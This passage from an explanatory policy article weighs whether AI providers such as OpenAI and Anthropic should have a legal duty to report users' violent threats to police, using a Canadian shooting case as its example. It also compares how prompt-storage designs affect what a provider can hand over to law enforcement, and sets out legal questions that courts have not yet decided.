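The rule's main flaw may have been the word "imminent." The attack came eight months after the ban, and few people planning violence tell a chatbot when they will act. OpenAI was also judging the danger from text alone, while the police had been to the family's home over mental health concerns and had once removed guns, which they later returned. A report from OpenAI might have looked far more serious to officers who knew this. It still might not have prevented the attack, since the police would have needed legal grounds to act.

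Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI representatives and did not rule out legislation. In late February OpenAI told the government that it had loosened its criteria for referring cases to police and would now report an account like the one it had banned. It also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. Sam Altman apologised to the town in April.

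The public can't see how often OpenAI now uses the looser criteria. Its published tables count requests from governments but leave out cases that OpenAI reports on its own initiative.

### Should providers have a duty to report threats?

Two existing duties offer models. In many US states, therapists must take steps to protect an identifiable person whom a patient seriously threatens. This rule began with a 1976 California case. US providers must report apparent child sexual abuse material they find. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, about 160 times the number of government data requests it received in the same period.

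If providers had a duty to report threats, the decision would no longer be left to a company that may fear bad publicity or losing users' trust. Employees who want to call the police would also have a rule to cite. After banning the Tumbler Ridge user, OpenAI was probably the only organisation that knew what the user had written.

But threats are much harder to judge than abuse images. An image can be illegal whatever the reason for having it, whereas a novelist, a worried parent and someone planning to kill could all write the same description of a shooting. People who confide violent thoughts to a chatbot to help themselves resist them might stop confiding if doing so could lead police to visit their home. Visits by armed police are also dangerous, particularly for people in a mental health crisis.

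Providers also make many mistakes. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 of those bans after 398,000 appeals, so about one appeal in ten succeeded. Most of the bans presumably had nothing to do with violence, but at that volume, requiring a police report with every ban would be unworkable. Mistaken reports would also be harder to correct than mistaken bans, because a provider can restore an account far more easily than it can undo a police raid.

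The penalties could also distort providers' decisions. Companies would report almost anything that looked alarming if a law punished them only for failing to report. If the law applied only to threats a company knew about, the company could avoid the duty by not looking. The child abuse law has this weakness because it doesn't require providers to search. A duty to search would raise a constitutional problem in the United States, where courts can treat a private company's search as the government's own if the government required it.

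A narrower law could require providers to report a user only after a trained reviewer had read the exchange and concluded that the user seriously intended to kill or injure someone, whether or not the attack seemed imminent. Providers would publish how many people they reported, and police would publish how many reports led to a confirmed threat. If only one report in 500 led to a confirmed threat, legislators would know the threshold was too low.

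When the customer is a business, the person to report may be an end user whose name the provider doesn't know. A hospital could identify a patient who had threatened someone through its chatbot, and it already has professional duties about such threats. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing would also leave the customer to decide whether to report someone.

### What each storage design leaves for a demand

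| Design | Readable text the provider could hand over | Other records it usually has |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | Everything the user hasn't deleted, and recent deletions | Name, payment details, IP addresses |
| Ordinary API terms | About 30 days, and flagged text for longer at Anthropic | Account details, classifier scores |
| ZDR | None, apart from stated exceptions | Account details; classifier results at Anthropic |
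| Storage in the customer's cloud account | Probably none | Account details, some form of alert |
| OpenAI's Private Retention | What it has logged, if it can obtain the key | Account details, alerts |
| Confidential computing | None from past queries, if the system works as designed | Account details, time and size of requests |

In every row, the provider can still tell police who paid for an account and when someone used it. That may be enough to identify a journalist's source or a company's secret project, even without the text of any query.

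If the customer holds the records instead of the provider, legal demands for them go to the customer. A bank that gets a warrant for its own logs knows about it and can challenge it in court. If the provider holds the logs, a judge can forbid it to tell the bank about the warrant. Anthropic asks government agencies to go directly to the customer where possible, but an agency that suspects the customer will usually prefer not to.

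Even when the customer owns the storage, as under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, police can serve a warrant on the cloud company that holds the records. That company can hand over readable text only if it can use the encryption key. The customer also remains subject to civil discovery in its own lawsuits and may have to produce a month of prompts that it would not otherwise have kept.

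### What courts have yet to decide

It's unclear whether a court could order a provider to start recording a ZDR customer's prompts. Wang's 2025 order didn't affect these customers. But in *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* in 2007, a federal court in California held that data passing briefly through a server's memory counted as evidence, and ordered a file-sharing site, TorrentSpy, to begin logging its users' activity. A court could apply the same reasoning to prompts, although storing the confidential work of thousands of uninvolved businesses would be much harder to justify.

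It is unclear whether a court could make a provider rewrite its software to defeat its own protections, for example by sending one suspect's queries to an ordinary server instead of a protected one. The FBI obtained a similar order in 2016, when a judge told Apple to help break into a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple objected, and the government dropped the case after finding another way in, so no higher court ruled on the order.

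The status of AI providers under the SCA is also unsettled, as is the validity of a warrant to identify everyone who entered a certain prompt. *Chatrie* suggests that police need a warrant for such a search, but lower courts still have to decide whether any warrant can be specific enough when the search begins with millions of people who are not suspects. Before the ruling, Pfefferkorn expected litigants to spend years arguing over how it applies to AI, because lower courts had read *Carpenter* narrowly in cases about other kinds of digital records.
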